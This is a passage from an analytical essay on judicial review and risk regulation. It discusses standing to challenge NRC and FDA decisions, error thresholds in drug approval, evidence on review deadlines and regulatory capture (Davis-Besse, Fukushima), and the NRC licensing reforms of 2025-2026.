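Americans United for Life's *What Did SCOTUS Decide in FDA v. AHM* (2024) treated the opinion as a "roadmap" for doctors who want to sue in future. Louisiana, which bans nearly all abortions, then challenged the rules that let patients receive the abortion pill by mail. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in May, as KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) describes. Back in the Fifth Circuit, the FDA argued that restoring in-person dispensing would disrupt its review of the drug and "threaten chaos", according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. Law360 also reported that the judges pressed Louisiana on its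 standing at the September hearing.

### A neighbor whom the agency kept out

A concrete injury is not always enough. In 2021 the NRC gave Interim Storage Partners a 40-year license to store spent nuclear fuel in Andrews County, Texas, where the company might eventually store 40,000 metric tons. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil wells in the region, had asked to take part in the licensing hearing. The NRC agreed that the project might affect Fasken's interests, but refused to admit Fasken because it had not shown a "genuine dispute" on an important issue of law or fact. Texas submitted comments but never asked to join the hearing.

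Both sued, and the Fifth Circuit canceled the license. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Under the Hobbs Act of 1950, only a "party" to the agency's proceeding may challenge the resulting license, and only within 60 days. Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that only the applicant and those the NRC has admitted to the hearing are parties. The Court therefore did not decide whether the NRC had the power to license the site.

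In dissent, Neil Gorsuch compared letting an agency choose who may sue it to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Kavanaugh answered that Fasken had been able to appeal its exclusion, and had lost. *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste* (Haemer, 2025) suggests that poor advocacy may have contributed to the defeat. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that had supported the challengers, says the ruling lets the NRC keep blocking judicial scrutiny.

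Kavanaugh's answer is fair to Texas, which skipped a step that other objectors took. It is less fair to Fasken, because an appeal against exclusion mostly concerns whether the objection met the agency's own rules for admission. Those rules may now be open to challenge. Gorsuch noted that the D.C. Circuit had relied on *Chevron* when it upheld them in 1990, so a future neighbor could ask judges to compare them again with the Act, which says the NRC "shall admit" anyone whose interest a license may affect.

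### When the FDA refuses a product

Companies that an agency turns down can get into court much more easily. Since 2009, the maker of a new tobacco product has had to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Congress told the FDA to weigh smokers who might quit against non-smokers who might start. In 2021 the agency rejected more than a million applications for flavored e-cigarettes.

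Two makers of dessert, candy and fruit flavors for e-cigarettes complained that the FDA had changed its demands after they applied. The agency had also called their plans for keeping the products away from children "critical", but then did not read them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025), the agency explained that no such plan that it had reviewed had overcome the risks of flavored products.

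The Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers who relied on the old policy. The justices found the FDA's demands for evidence consistent enough with its earlier guidance. They sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether the FDA's failure to consider the marketing plans had made any difference.

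Deference thus protects refusals as well as approvals. But the companies did get a full hearing on the agency's reasons. In June 2025, two days after the Texas ruling, the Court held that shops wanting to sell a refused e-cigarette could also sue, because the tobacco law allows "any person adversely affected" by a denial to challenge it in court. That clause does not cover decisions to allow a product onto the market.

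People worried about the risks sometimes succeed by suing over an agency's delay in requiring approval. The FDA had let e-cigarettes stay on sale for years while their makers prepared applications. Pediatricians and health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge set a deadline for the applications.

### A refused utility and a worried neighbor

Suppose the NRC refuses to license one utility's reactor but licenses another's. The first utility wants to sue because it thinks NRC staff changed their safety demands halfway through the review. A woman who lives five miles from the licensed plant also wants to sue, because she thinks its evacuation plan ignores people without cars.

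| Hurdle | Refused utility | Worried neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a party | Automatic, because it applied | Must request a hearing and show a genuine dispute on an important issue |
| Proving injury | Easy: it has lost its project | Harder if she can point only to a small chance of an accident |
| Gathering evidence | Has its own engineers and design files | Needs experts, often before the staff finish their safety evaluation |
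| Persuading the judges | Must show poor reasoning or a legal error | Must show the same |
| Result of winning | Usually a new decision, which may be another refusal | Usually a new explanation, and perhaps the same license |

The neighbor's biggest obstacle is probably the agency's hearing rule. The NRC ordinarily presumes that a new reactor affects everyone within 50 miles, so she can easily show an interest. But she must also identify a specific flaw and support it with facts or expert opinion. If she misses the deadline, she can later ask the NRC to act against the plant, but courts generally will not review a refusal.

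A person living near a hazardous plant would probably have standing to sue, though not necessarily because of the risk of an accident. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court let people near two planned nuclear plants sue because the plants would warm local lakes and routinely release a little radiation. The Court did not decide whether the chance of an accident would have been enough.

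Because a refused company can nearly always sue, these rules give an agency a reason to explain its refusals more carefully than its approvals, and in that respect court review favors approval. The effect may be modest, because companies often withdraw applications that are going badly, and drug makers hesitate to sue an agency whose goodwill they will need for their next product.

Neighbors who sue can make a project more expensive even if they lose, because the utility pays interest on borrowed money while the case continues. The delay can also persuade investors to leave. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, studied appeals court cases under the National Environmental Policy Act from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, and the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review. The 2025 rulings on environmental studies and on who may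 sue should reduce opponents' power to delay projects, making judicial review more favorable to approval.

### Better reasons or slower decisions

There is some evidence that judges improve agencies' decisions, as Seidenfeld hoped. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in *To the Chevron Station* (1990) that when courts sent decisions back to federal agencies, the challengers won major changes about 40 percent of the time. Officials who expect a lawsuit may also reason more carefully from the start, an effect that a study of court cases cannot measure.

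Mashaw, who defends broad delegation, is less impressed. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), he and David Harfst argued that hostile court rulings had led the federal car-safety agency to write fewer safety rules and rely on recalls, which were easier to defend in court but probably saved fewer lives. Other researchers doubt that this happens generally. Jason and Susan Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) found that agencies had still issued many rules fairly quickly.

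Slower decisions can increase risk. Stephen Breyer, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1978 that strict review of reactors could push utilities toward coal, which might well kill more people. A judge who hears only about a reactor's dangers has no good way to compare the two risks, but Congress can compare them, and so can an agency if its statute allows.

The objection that unelected judges displace the people's representatives is strongest when judges evaluate the science themselves, as one judge in Texas did in moving to take mifepristone off the market. The objection is much weaker when judges enforce a duty that Congress imposed, as they did in *Calvert Cliffs* and in the 2013 order requiring the NRC to resume its Yucca Mountain review.

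Congress could make it easier for people near nuclear sites to sue over NRC licenses by changing "party" to "person" in the Hobbs Act for those cases. The Act lets a "party aggrieved" sue, whereas the general law on suing agencies, passed four years earlier, uses "person". With that change, Fasken could have argued in court that the NRC had no power to license the storage site. The woman worried about the evacuation plan could make the NRC defend it in court. But if she argued that a risk of two in a million was simply too high, the judges would still tell her that the question was for Congress.

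## Whether drug reviewers err toward caution or haste

Courts leave most scientific judgments about a drug to the FDA, so patients depend on its reviewers to get them right. Reviewers can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by refusing or delaying a good one. Demanding more evidence prevents some wrongful approvals but causes more wrongful refusals and delays, and Congress has never said how many of these it would accept to prevent a wrongful approval.

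### What a reviewer has to fear

In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, kept asking for more safety data, and the drug still hadn't been approved when doctors in Europe linked it to birth defects. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, recognition that reviewers don't get for approving a good drug a year early.

Reviewers are also more likely to be blamed for approving a bad drug than for keeping out a good one. At least some of the people a bad drug kills can be identified, and newspapers can report how they died. People also die when the FDA keeps out a good drug, but nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) places them in an "invisible graveyard". On this argument, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will ask for more evidence than patients would want.

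But the people waiting for a drug are sometimes visible. AIDS patients organized, and they and the drug companies can complain to Congress. Since 1992, the FDA has also had to meet deadlines in return for the fees it collects from applicants. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that a missed deadline is easy to see and could quickly lose the agency money. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. So a reviewer close to a deadline may have more to fear from caution than from haste.

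### How many bad approvals a missed drug is worth

Suppose companies test 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 300 work. A trial's false-positive rate is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, and its power is the chance that an effective drug passes.

| | Stricter test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 10% |
| Power | 80% | 90% |
| Ineffective drugs wrongly approved, on average | 17.5 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
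| Effective drugs missed, on average | 60 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Share of approved drugs that do not work | 7% | 21% |

Under the looser test, reviewers approve 30 more good drugs but also 52.5 more bad ones. It is better only if rejecting a good drug does more than 1.75 times as much harm as approving a bad one.

The figure of 1.75 depends on how many candidates work. If only 100 of the 1,000 did, a missed drug would have to do 6.75 times as much harm. False-positive rates are easy to misread for the same reason. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) gives an example in which one treatment in ten works and the tests have a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power. In that case, 36 percent of the positive results are false.

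Researchers can use past trials to estimate how many drug candidates work, but weighing the harm of missing a good drug against the harm of approving a bad one takes a value judgment that no trial can settle. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer and someone with mildly raised blood pressure could reasonably weigh those harms very differently.

It is hard to say who made this judgment for the public. Congress asked for "substantial evidence" but set no error rates. The usual 2.5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power are conventions, which Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call arbitrary and trace to quality testing in manufacturing. According to *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), trial designers normally fix the false-positive rate first and then get as much power as they can, so they never have to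 state a ratio between the two kinds of error. The paper compares the problem to the mathematician Laplace's question of how many votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Legislatures usually set that number openly.

The FDA has also traditionally asked for two successful trials. If each had the error rates of the stricter test, an ineffective drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts, but the agency would miss 108 of the 300 good drugs instead of 60.

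The FDA has begun to accept other methods in draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment that the first approach the draft offers is still to calibrate the trial to the false-positive rate. The FDA says its guidance generally does not create legally enforceable duties, so the draft is far from a decision by Congress.

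### Thresholds that depend on the disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo tried to replace the convention with a calculation. They used American data on deaths and disability to score the severity of 25 deadly diseases from 0 to 1, where 1 is equivalent to death. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They used the severity score as the measure of each patient's loss if the FDA refuses an effective drug. They set the harm from an ineffective drug at 0.07 for every disease, based on data about the adverse effects of medical treatment generally. They also counted the harm of the trial itself, including the delay for patients outside it.

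They then looked for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected cost. For pancreatic cancer, the best false-positive rate was 27.9 percent, about eleven times the conventional one. It was 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and about 5 percent for Alzheimer's disease. For diabetes and prostate cancer it was below 1.5 percent, so the conventional rate was too loose for those diseases. The published version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat 2019) gives a range of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

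The same calculation can be used to find when the conventional tests would be best. On the paper's assumptions, this would be true only if missing a good drug harmed patients less than two-thirds as much as approving a bad one. Most people with pancreatic cancer would probably consider missing a good drug worse than that.

The exact thresholds deserve less confidence than the idea behind them, because they assume that half of all candidate drugs work. If 60 percent did, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2 percent. If 30 percent did, as in the example above, it would be roughly 11 percent. That is still more than four times the conventional threshold, so it still supports a looser standard for pancreatic cancer. But a small change in the share of drugs that reviewers expect to work can double or halve the best threshold.

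A looser threshold also changes what companies submit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes that a large trial costs $200 million. If ineffective drugs passed 28 percent of the time, a company would expect to profit from testing a drug it knew was useless whenever approval was worth more than about $714 million. At 2.5 percent, approval would have to be worth more than $8 billion. The paper therefore suggests that the FDA might loosen the threshold for less lucrative drugs. An earlier paper, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), acknowledges that this kind of model simplifies by assuming companies earn the full reward even for drugs that do not work. Aducanumab shows that they may not, since few patients took it after the FDA approved it.

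### The fall in new drugs after 1962

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm caused by caution. He studied the 1962 amendments, which made companies prove that their drugs worked. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs with new chemical ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier period to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and used demand for new drugs to estimate what patients had lost.

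According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the incidence of ineffective drugs. He estimated the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

Comparing the years before and after 1962 cannot easily separate the law's effects from those of other changes. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more careful even if Congress had done nothing. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which had different drug rules, and still attributed part of the American decline to regulation.

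Peltzman's use of demand to value the missing drugs is more doubtful, because demand is a good guide to a drug's value only if doctors can tell what works. Congress had passed the law because it thought they often could not. Peltzman believed doctors soon gave up on useless drugs, but when the government reviewed drugs it had allowed before 1962, it eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, and many had been on sale for years. His study is good evidence that the law kept drugs off the market, but much weaker evidence about how many of them were worth having.

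### Fees, deadlines and later safety problems

By the 1980s, critics complained more about the years the FDA took to approve drugs than about good drugs it refused. The 1992 fees paid for more reviewers. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fee law to 9.9 months after 2012. With more reviewers, faster reviews need not be worse, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter suspected that the deadlines were doing harm.

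*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. It first reported that 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, against 3 percent of the others. The FDA said it could not replicate the numbers. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, the agency's most serious kind, but said that the FDA's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. These are about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so a few missing warnings could change the comparison substantially.

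The 2012 study covered a longer period and controlled for more factors, including the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the monthly approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it had fallen sharply by the eighth. Among 337 drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers short of time neglect the last stage of review, when they finalize the label and plan how to manage known risks.

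Three FDA researchers, two of whom had disputed the 2008 study, then reexamined the question. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. One such explanation might be that drugs with worrying results take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. After correcting both problems, the researchers found no robust or statistically significant effect.

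Other studies do not settle the dispute, but they make it harder to blame speed itself. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reports a study that found 1.9 times as many later safety events for near-deadline approvals, but fewer than half as many for drugs reviewed in under 200 days. Perhaps the quickest reviews went to the drugs with the clearest evidence. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) concluded that reviewers probably could not have detected most of the later problems from the data they had. If so, longer reviews would have delayed these drugs without making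 them safer.

Reviewers also seem to rush to finish pending work before holidays and the end of the year, even when no law requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that agencies in the United States, Europe and Asia issued about 19 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice the monthly average for the rest of the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asian countries. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, and the December drugs were no more novel or complex than others.

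Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed drug approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate is rough, partly because popular drugs attract more reports of side effects whether or not they are more dangerous. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The end of December is an arbitrary time to relax the standard, but the economists concede that some rushing could do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious.

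Most of this research has the same difficulty, because it counts the harm from approved drugs and has little to compare it with. *Special FDA designations for drug development* offers one comparison. Drugs given priority review were twice as likely to need safety-related or other label changes as drugs given the longer standard review. But their median benefit was 0.175 years of healthy life per patient, or about two months, compared with less than three days for standard-review drugs. A later boxed warning is therefore weak evidence that the FDA should have refused the drug.

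### A reputation before several audiences

One explanation for haste is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It is natural to suspect capture in an agency funded largely by drug company fees. But capture does not explain well why the same companies complained about the FDA's delays throughout the 1970s and 1980s.

Carpenter offers a different account in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs. He argues that the agency's power comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. Companies obey an agency that doctors and voters trust, and politicians hesitate to weaken it. Officials therefore protect that reputation, which also limits what they can do.

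The FDA has to maintain its reputation with several audiences. The public wants to believe that the agency has kept it safe. Scientists look at the quality of the evidence, patients and companies notice delay, and members of Congress hear from all of them. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that an agency can show a "good cop face" to one audience and a "bad cop face" to another. After thalidomide, the greatest threat to the FDA's reputation was another disaster. During the AIDS crisis, it was the charge that officials were letting people die, and after 1992 a missed deadline also became a public failure.

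Unlike capture, this explanation fits both the caution and the haste. But it may fit too much, because a historian with enough audiences to choose from can find one to explain almost any decision afterwards. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds it less useful on what motivates regulators. A fair test would be to identify the audience officials fear most before they make a decision, and then predict whether they will lean toward caution or haste.

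If Carpenter is right, the public has some influence over drug approvals without voting on them, because officials care what people think. Only people who are paying attention have that influence, which excludes those who do not know that a product endangers them.

### When a mistake harms people who never used the product

In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the harm from either mistake is proportional to the number of patients, so the ratio between the two harms stays the same however many patients there are. The model leaves out people who never take the drug, which is a reasonable simplification for most medicines.

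Suppose 100,000 people have a deadly disease. On the paper's scale, where a death counts as 1, rejecting a good drug does 0.7 of harm to each of them, and approving a bad one does 0.07. Rejecting a good drug therefore does as much total harm as 70,000 deaths, and approving a bad one as much as 7,000. The ratio is ten, far above 1.75, so the looser test in the earlier example is clearly better.

Now suppose that every wrongly approved product also has a 5 percent chance of killing a million people who never used it. Each wrongful approval then causes 50,000 more expected deaths. The ratio falls to about 1.2, which makes the stricter test better. The stricter test is better at any chance above about 3.3 percent, however desperate the patients are.

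Refusing a product, like approving one, can harm people who would never use it. Refusing a good vaccine exposes people to disease even if they would not have taken it, and refusing a safe reactor may keep a coal plant running. An agency therefore has to estimate the danger to outsiders from refusal as well as from approval.

Expected deaths may also be the wrong measure for very large accidents. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs a year and can withdraw the ones that turn out badly, so its mistakes partly average out. A regulator could not undo an accident that killed a million people. Many people would accept a higher average number of deaths to avoid any chance of such an accident, and others would not. Reviewers have no special authority to make this value judgment either.

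Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients' representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, drug executives and policymakers, estimate the harm from approving a bad drug and from rejecting a good one. FDA officials would keep the final decision. This makes sense for pancreatic cancer, because patients suffer most from both mistakes. It would be a bad way to set the standard for a product that could kill a million bystanders, because the people with the most to lose would not be on the board. Congress could set the standard for such products by voting on how many good ones it would give up to keep out one catastrophic one.

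## Whether nuclear licensing withstands political and industry pressure

The NRC licenses far fewer reactors than the FDA approves drugs, and serious accidents are so rare that the agency could yield to a company or a president for decades before anyone was hurt. Evidence of whether it yields to pressure therefore has to come mostly from how it makes decisions.

### What would count as capture

In 1952, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created to restrain the railroads, had come to depend on them for political support. Scholars now call this regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is normal, because industries seek out regulation and shape it, often to keep out competitors. On Stigler's view, even a slow and strict agency might be captured if its strictness protected the owners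 of existing plants from new designs.

An idea of capture this loose is hard to disprove. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and helped bring it about. Licensing the hypothetical reactor without its $50 million barrier would please the utility, but would not by itself show capture, because the public also wants cheap electricity. There would be much stronger evidence of capture if the utility had persuaded managers to lower their engineers' risk estimate without new data.

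Elected officials sometimes want what the industry wants, and following them does not by itself mean an agency has been captured. A president or Congress can properly tell the NRC to work faster if they do it openly, stay within the statute, and treat all applicants alike. Private calls about one plant, punishment of staff who object, and safety findings that change to fit a deadline are much stronger signs of capture.

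### The commission that promoted what it licensed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to keep it safe. These duties conflicted when safety findings were unfavorable. In 1957, the commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Its scientists revisited the estimate for larger plants in 1964 and 1965 and found that as many as 45,000 deaths were possible. The commission withheld the new figure until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for it.

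The commission also held long public hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor from melting if it loses its coolant. Under questioning by opponents of nuclear power, some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted the calculations behind its rules.

These episodes show a bias toward nuclear power, but they are weaker evidence that the industry had captured the commission. Congress had ordered the commission to promote reactors, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted more of them, so its leaders might have behaved this way even if no company had asked them to. Congress ended the commission's double role as promoter and regulator in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975, and promotion eventually went to the Department of Energy.

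### Davis-Besse

In August 2001, the NRC asked the owners of certain plants to check by the end of the year for cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that broke off could let cooling water escape. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date of February 16.

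After the shutdown, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid. The hole went through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6-in-1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core over a year.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy expense. The inspector general also found that staff had come close to requiring proof of danger before shutting a plant, although licensing is supposed to put the burden of proof on the company. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman and later a coauthor of Bowen's history of licensing, rejected these conclusions and defended the staff's judgment that a short delay was safe.

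FirstEnergy employees had also knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, which the company admitted in 2006 when it agreed to pay $28 million. So the company had acted in its own interest and obtained a concession, as Carpenter and Moss's test requires, but the officials who granted it did not know about the hole. An agency that relies on a company's own inspections can serve the company unintentionally.

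### The Fukushima inquiry

The evidence against Japan's regulators was stronger. In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In July 2012, the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO.

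Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much like the US arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. The commission found that by 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could knock out all its electricity, yet the regulator did not make TEPCO fix the problem. In the early 1990s, when officials were considering whether plants should have to prepare for a long power failure, they asked the utilities to help write the reasons for not requiring it. This is close to the evidence of regulatory capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for, because the industry supplied the argument for a weaker rule.

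The NRC compares well with Japan's regulators. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered American plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to explosion or fire. Japanese regulators learned of these measures but did not require them, and the parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident thought they might have prevented it. In 2012, Japan moved nuclear regulation to a new authority outside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

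### The charge that the NRC is too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC has the opposite fault. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025), points out that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

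NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing one application for design approval. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC finished certifying the design in January 2023. Applicants also pay for the NRC's time. At the 2025 rate of $318 an hour, a 100,000-hour review would cost about $32 million, though Congress has cut the rate for advanced reactors by more than half. Delay can cost more than the fees, since a company that has borrowed $500 million at 8 percent pays $40 million in interest for each extra year.

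The low number of new plants is weaker evidence against the NRC than it seems. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and interest rates were high. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors, and utilities finished only two, at Vogtle in Georgia. The agency licensed those two in less than four years, but they opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, mainly because of construction problems and unfinished designs.

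Critics can answer that safety rules also raise the cost of building a plant after the NRC has licensed it, and that slow reviews discourage companies from applying at all. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied decades of American construction costs and found that safety rules and falling productivity at building sites both contributed to the increase. The charge that the NRC is too cautious is therefore fairly convincing for small companies with new designs, but the NRC can't have been the main reason that utilities abandoned twelve reactors it had already licensed.

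### Eighteen months to decide

Trump's order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to take no more than 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor of any type. Congress had set a 25-month deadline in the ADVANCE Act, and only for certain applications, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. The NRC's earlier schedules were not binding. The White House is to enforce the new deadlines through fixed caps on the hourly fees the agency can collect. If a review runs over, the NRC has to pay for the extra work some other way, even if the applicant's poor paperwork caused the delay.

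In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC interprets the order as requiring approval by the deadline only when an application meets the rules. But refusals also require reasons, and staff who are short of time may find it easier to accept a doubtful answer than to defend a refusal.

The order also directs the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security when it licenses plants. If the agency used those benefits to justify a higher risk to people living near a plant, opponents could cite the 1987 ruling that barred it from considering cost when deciding what counts as adequate protection.

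### Part 53

The NRC issued the Part 53 licensing framework in March 2026 under NEIMA. The framework owes more to Congress than to the president, since the agency had proposed a version in October 2024, before Trump's order. The existing rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions one by one. Part 53 sets safety goals for any type of reactor and lets a company use risk calculations to show how it will meet them. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said in the NRC (2026) announcement that the framework would help companies build sooner while keeping safety at the forefront.

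Risk calculations are least reliable for reactors that nobody has operated. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists made this point in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021), and wanted the NRC to require prototype tests before licensing commercial versions. The old exemptions were slow to obtain, but for each one an engineer had to explain why a particular safeguard was unnecessary.

### The hearing that Congress made mandatory

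Congress first required hearings on reactor applications in 1957, partly because it distrusted the commission's double role. In 1962, Congress limited the requirement to construction permits. Licensing boards held the early hearings, some of which took years, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), an account by lawyers who advise the industry. In 2010, the commissioners decided to conduct the hearings on combined licenses themselves. They questioned the staff about its finished review, and the public could watch but not take part. Gregory Jaczko's dissent over the Vogtle license came at the end of such a hearing.

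A rule that took effect on May 15, 2026 ended the requirement that officials make environmental findings at these hearings. The Atomic Energy Commission had added that requirement after losing *Calvert Cliffs*. The NRC (2026) argues that the court had demanded only equal treatment for safety and the environment. Since the agency had dropped the list of required safety findings in 2007, it saw no legal need to keep the environmental ones. In June, it replaced the check on the staff's finished work with the early public meeting described above, which the staff run.

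The NRC's two main reasons for the change, given in the Federal Register, are that no agency has both promoted and regulated nuclear power since 1974, and that its staff already consult the commissioners and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards when an important issue arises. Three Mile Island Alert, a group that monitors nuclear plants in Pennsylvania, objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the new meeting produces no findings and that the NRC took no public comment on the change. It calls the first reason "fiction" because it believes the agency promotes nuclear power every day.

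Some members of Congress would go further than the NRC and abolish the mandatory hearing. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reports that one Republican and two Democrats have introduced a House bill to do so. If it passes, elected legislators will have removed the safeguard themselves. The Act still requires a "hearing", and since *Loper Bright* a judge would not defer to the NRC in deciding whether an evening of five-minute speeches counts as one.

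The change lets residents raise problems before the staff have made up their minds, but it also removes the occasion when commissioners had to defend the finished review in public.

### Faster contested hearings

A neighbor who wants to dispute a specific safety issue needs a contested hearing, and the NRC has changed these too. They used to start after the staff finished their technical review, and often took years. Under the rule the NRC announced on October 30, independent judges still preside, but hearings start as soon as practicable after the agency admits an objection. Most should finish in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

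The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) supports streamlining, arguing that parties have sometimes fought for years over issues that mattered little to safety. The NRC estimated in March that its proposal would save $51.7 million over five years.

Much of that saving comes from asking objectors to do more at the start. The March proposal required them to put more of their evidence in their first filing, reduced the exchange of documents, and set a date after which only critical new issues could enter the case, though it left time for a second round if new information emerged. Having to include more evidence in the first filing adds to the disadvantage of objectors who have no engineers of their own, like the woman worried about the evacuation plan.

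### Evidence from the Energy and War Departments

Since November 25, companies have been able to support an application with a safety authorization that the Department of Energy or the Department of War gave to a demonstration reactor. Before that, they had to show through analysis, tests, a prototype or experience that a new design's safety features worked. The order called for the NRC to review only new risks, not those that either department had already addressed.

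The NRC's final rule streamlines licensing for reactors that the DOE or DOW has already authorized, but a company must still explain how that authorization satisfies each NRC requirement and address any difference in design, site or hazard. The agency clarified the applicant's responsibilities after receiving 136 comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026).

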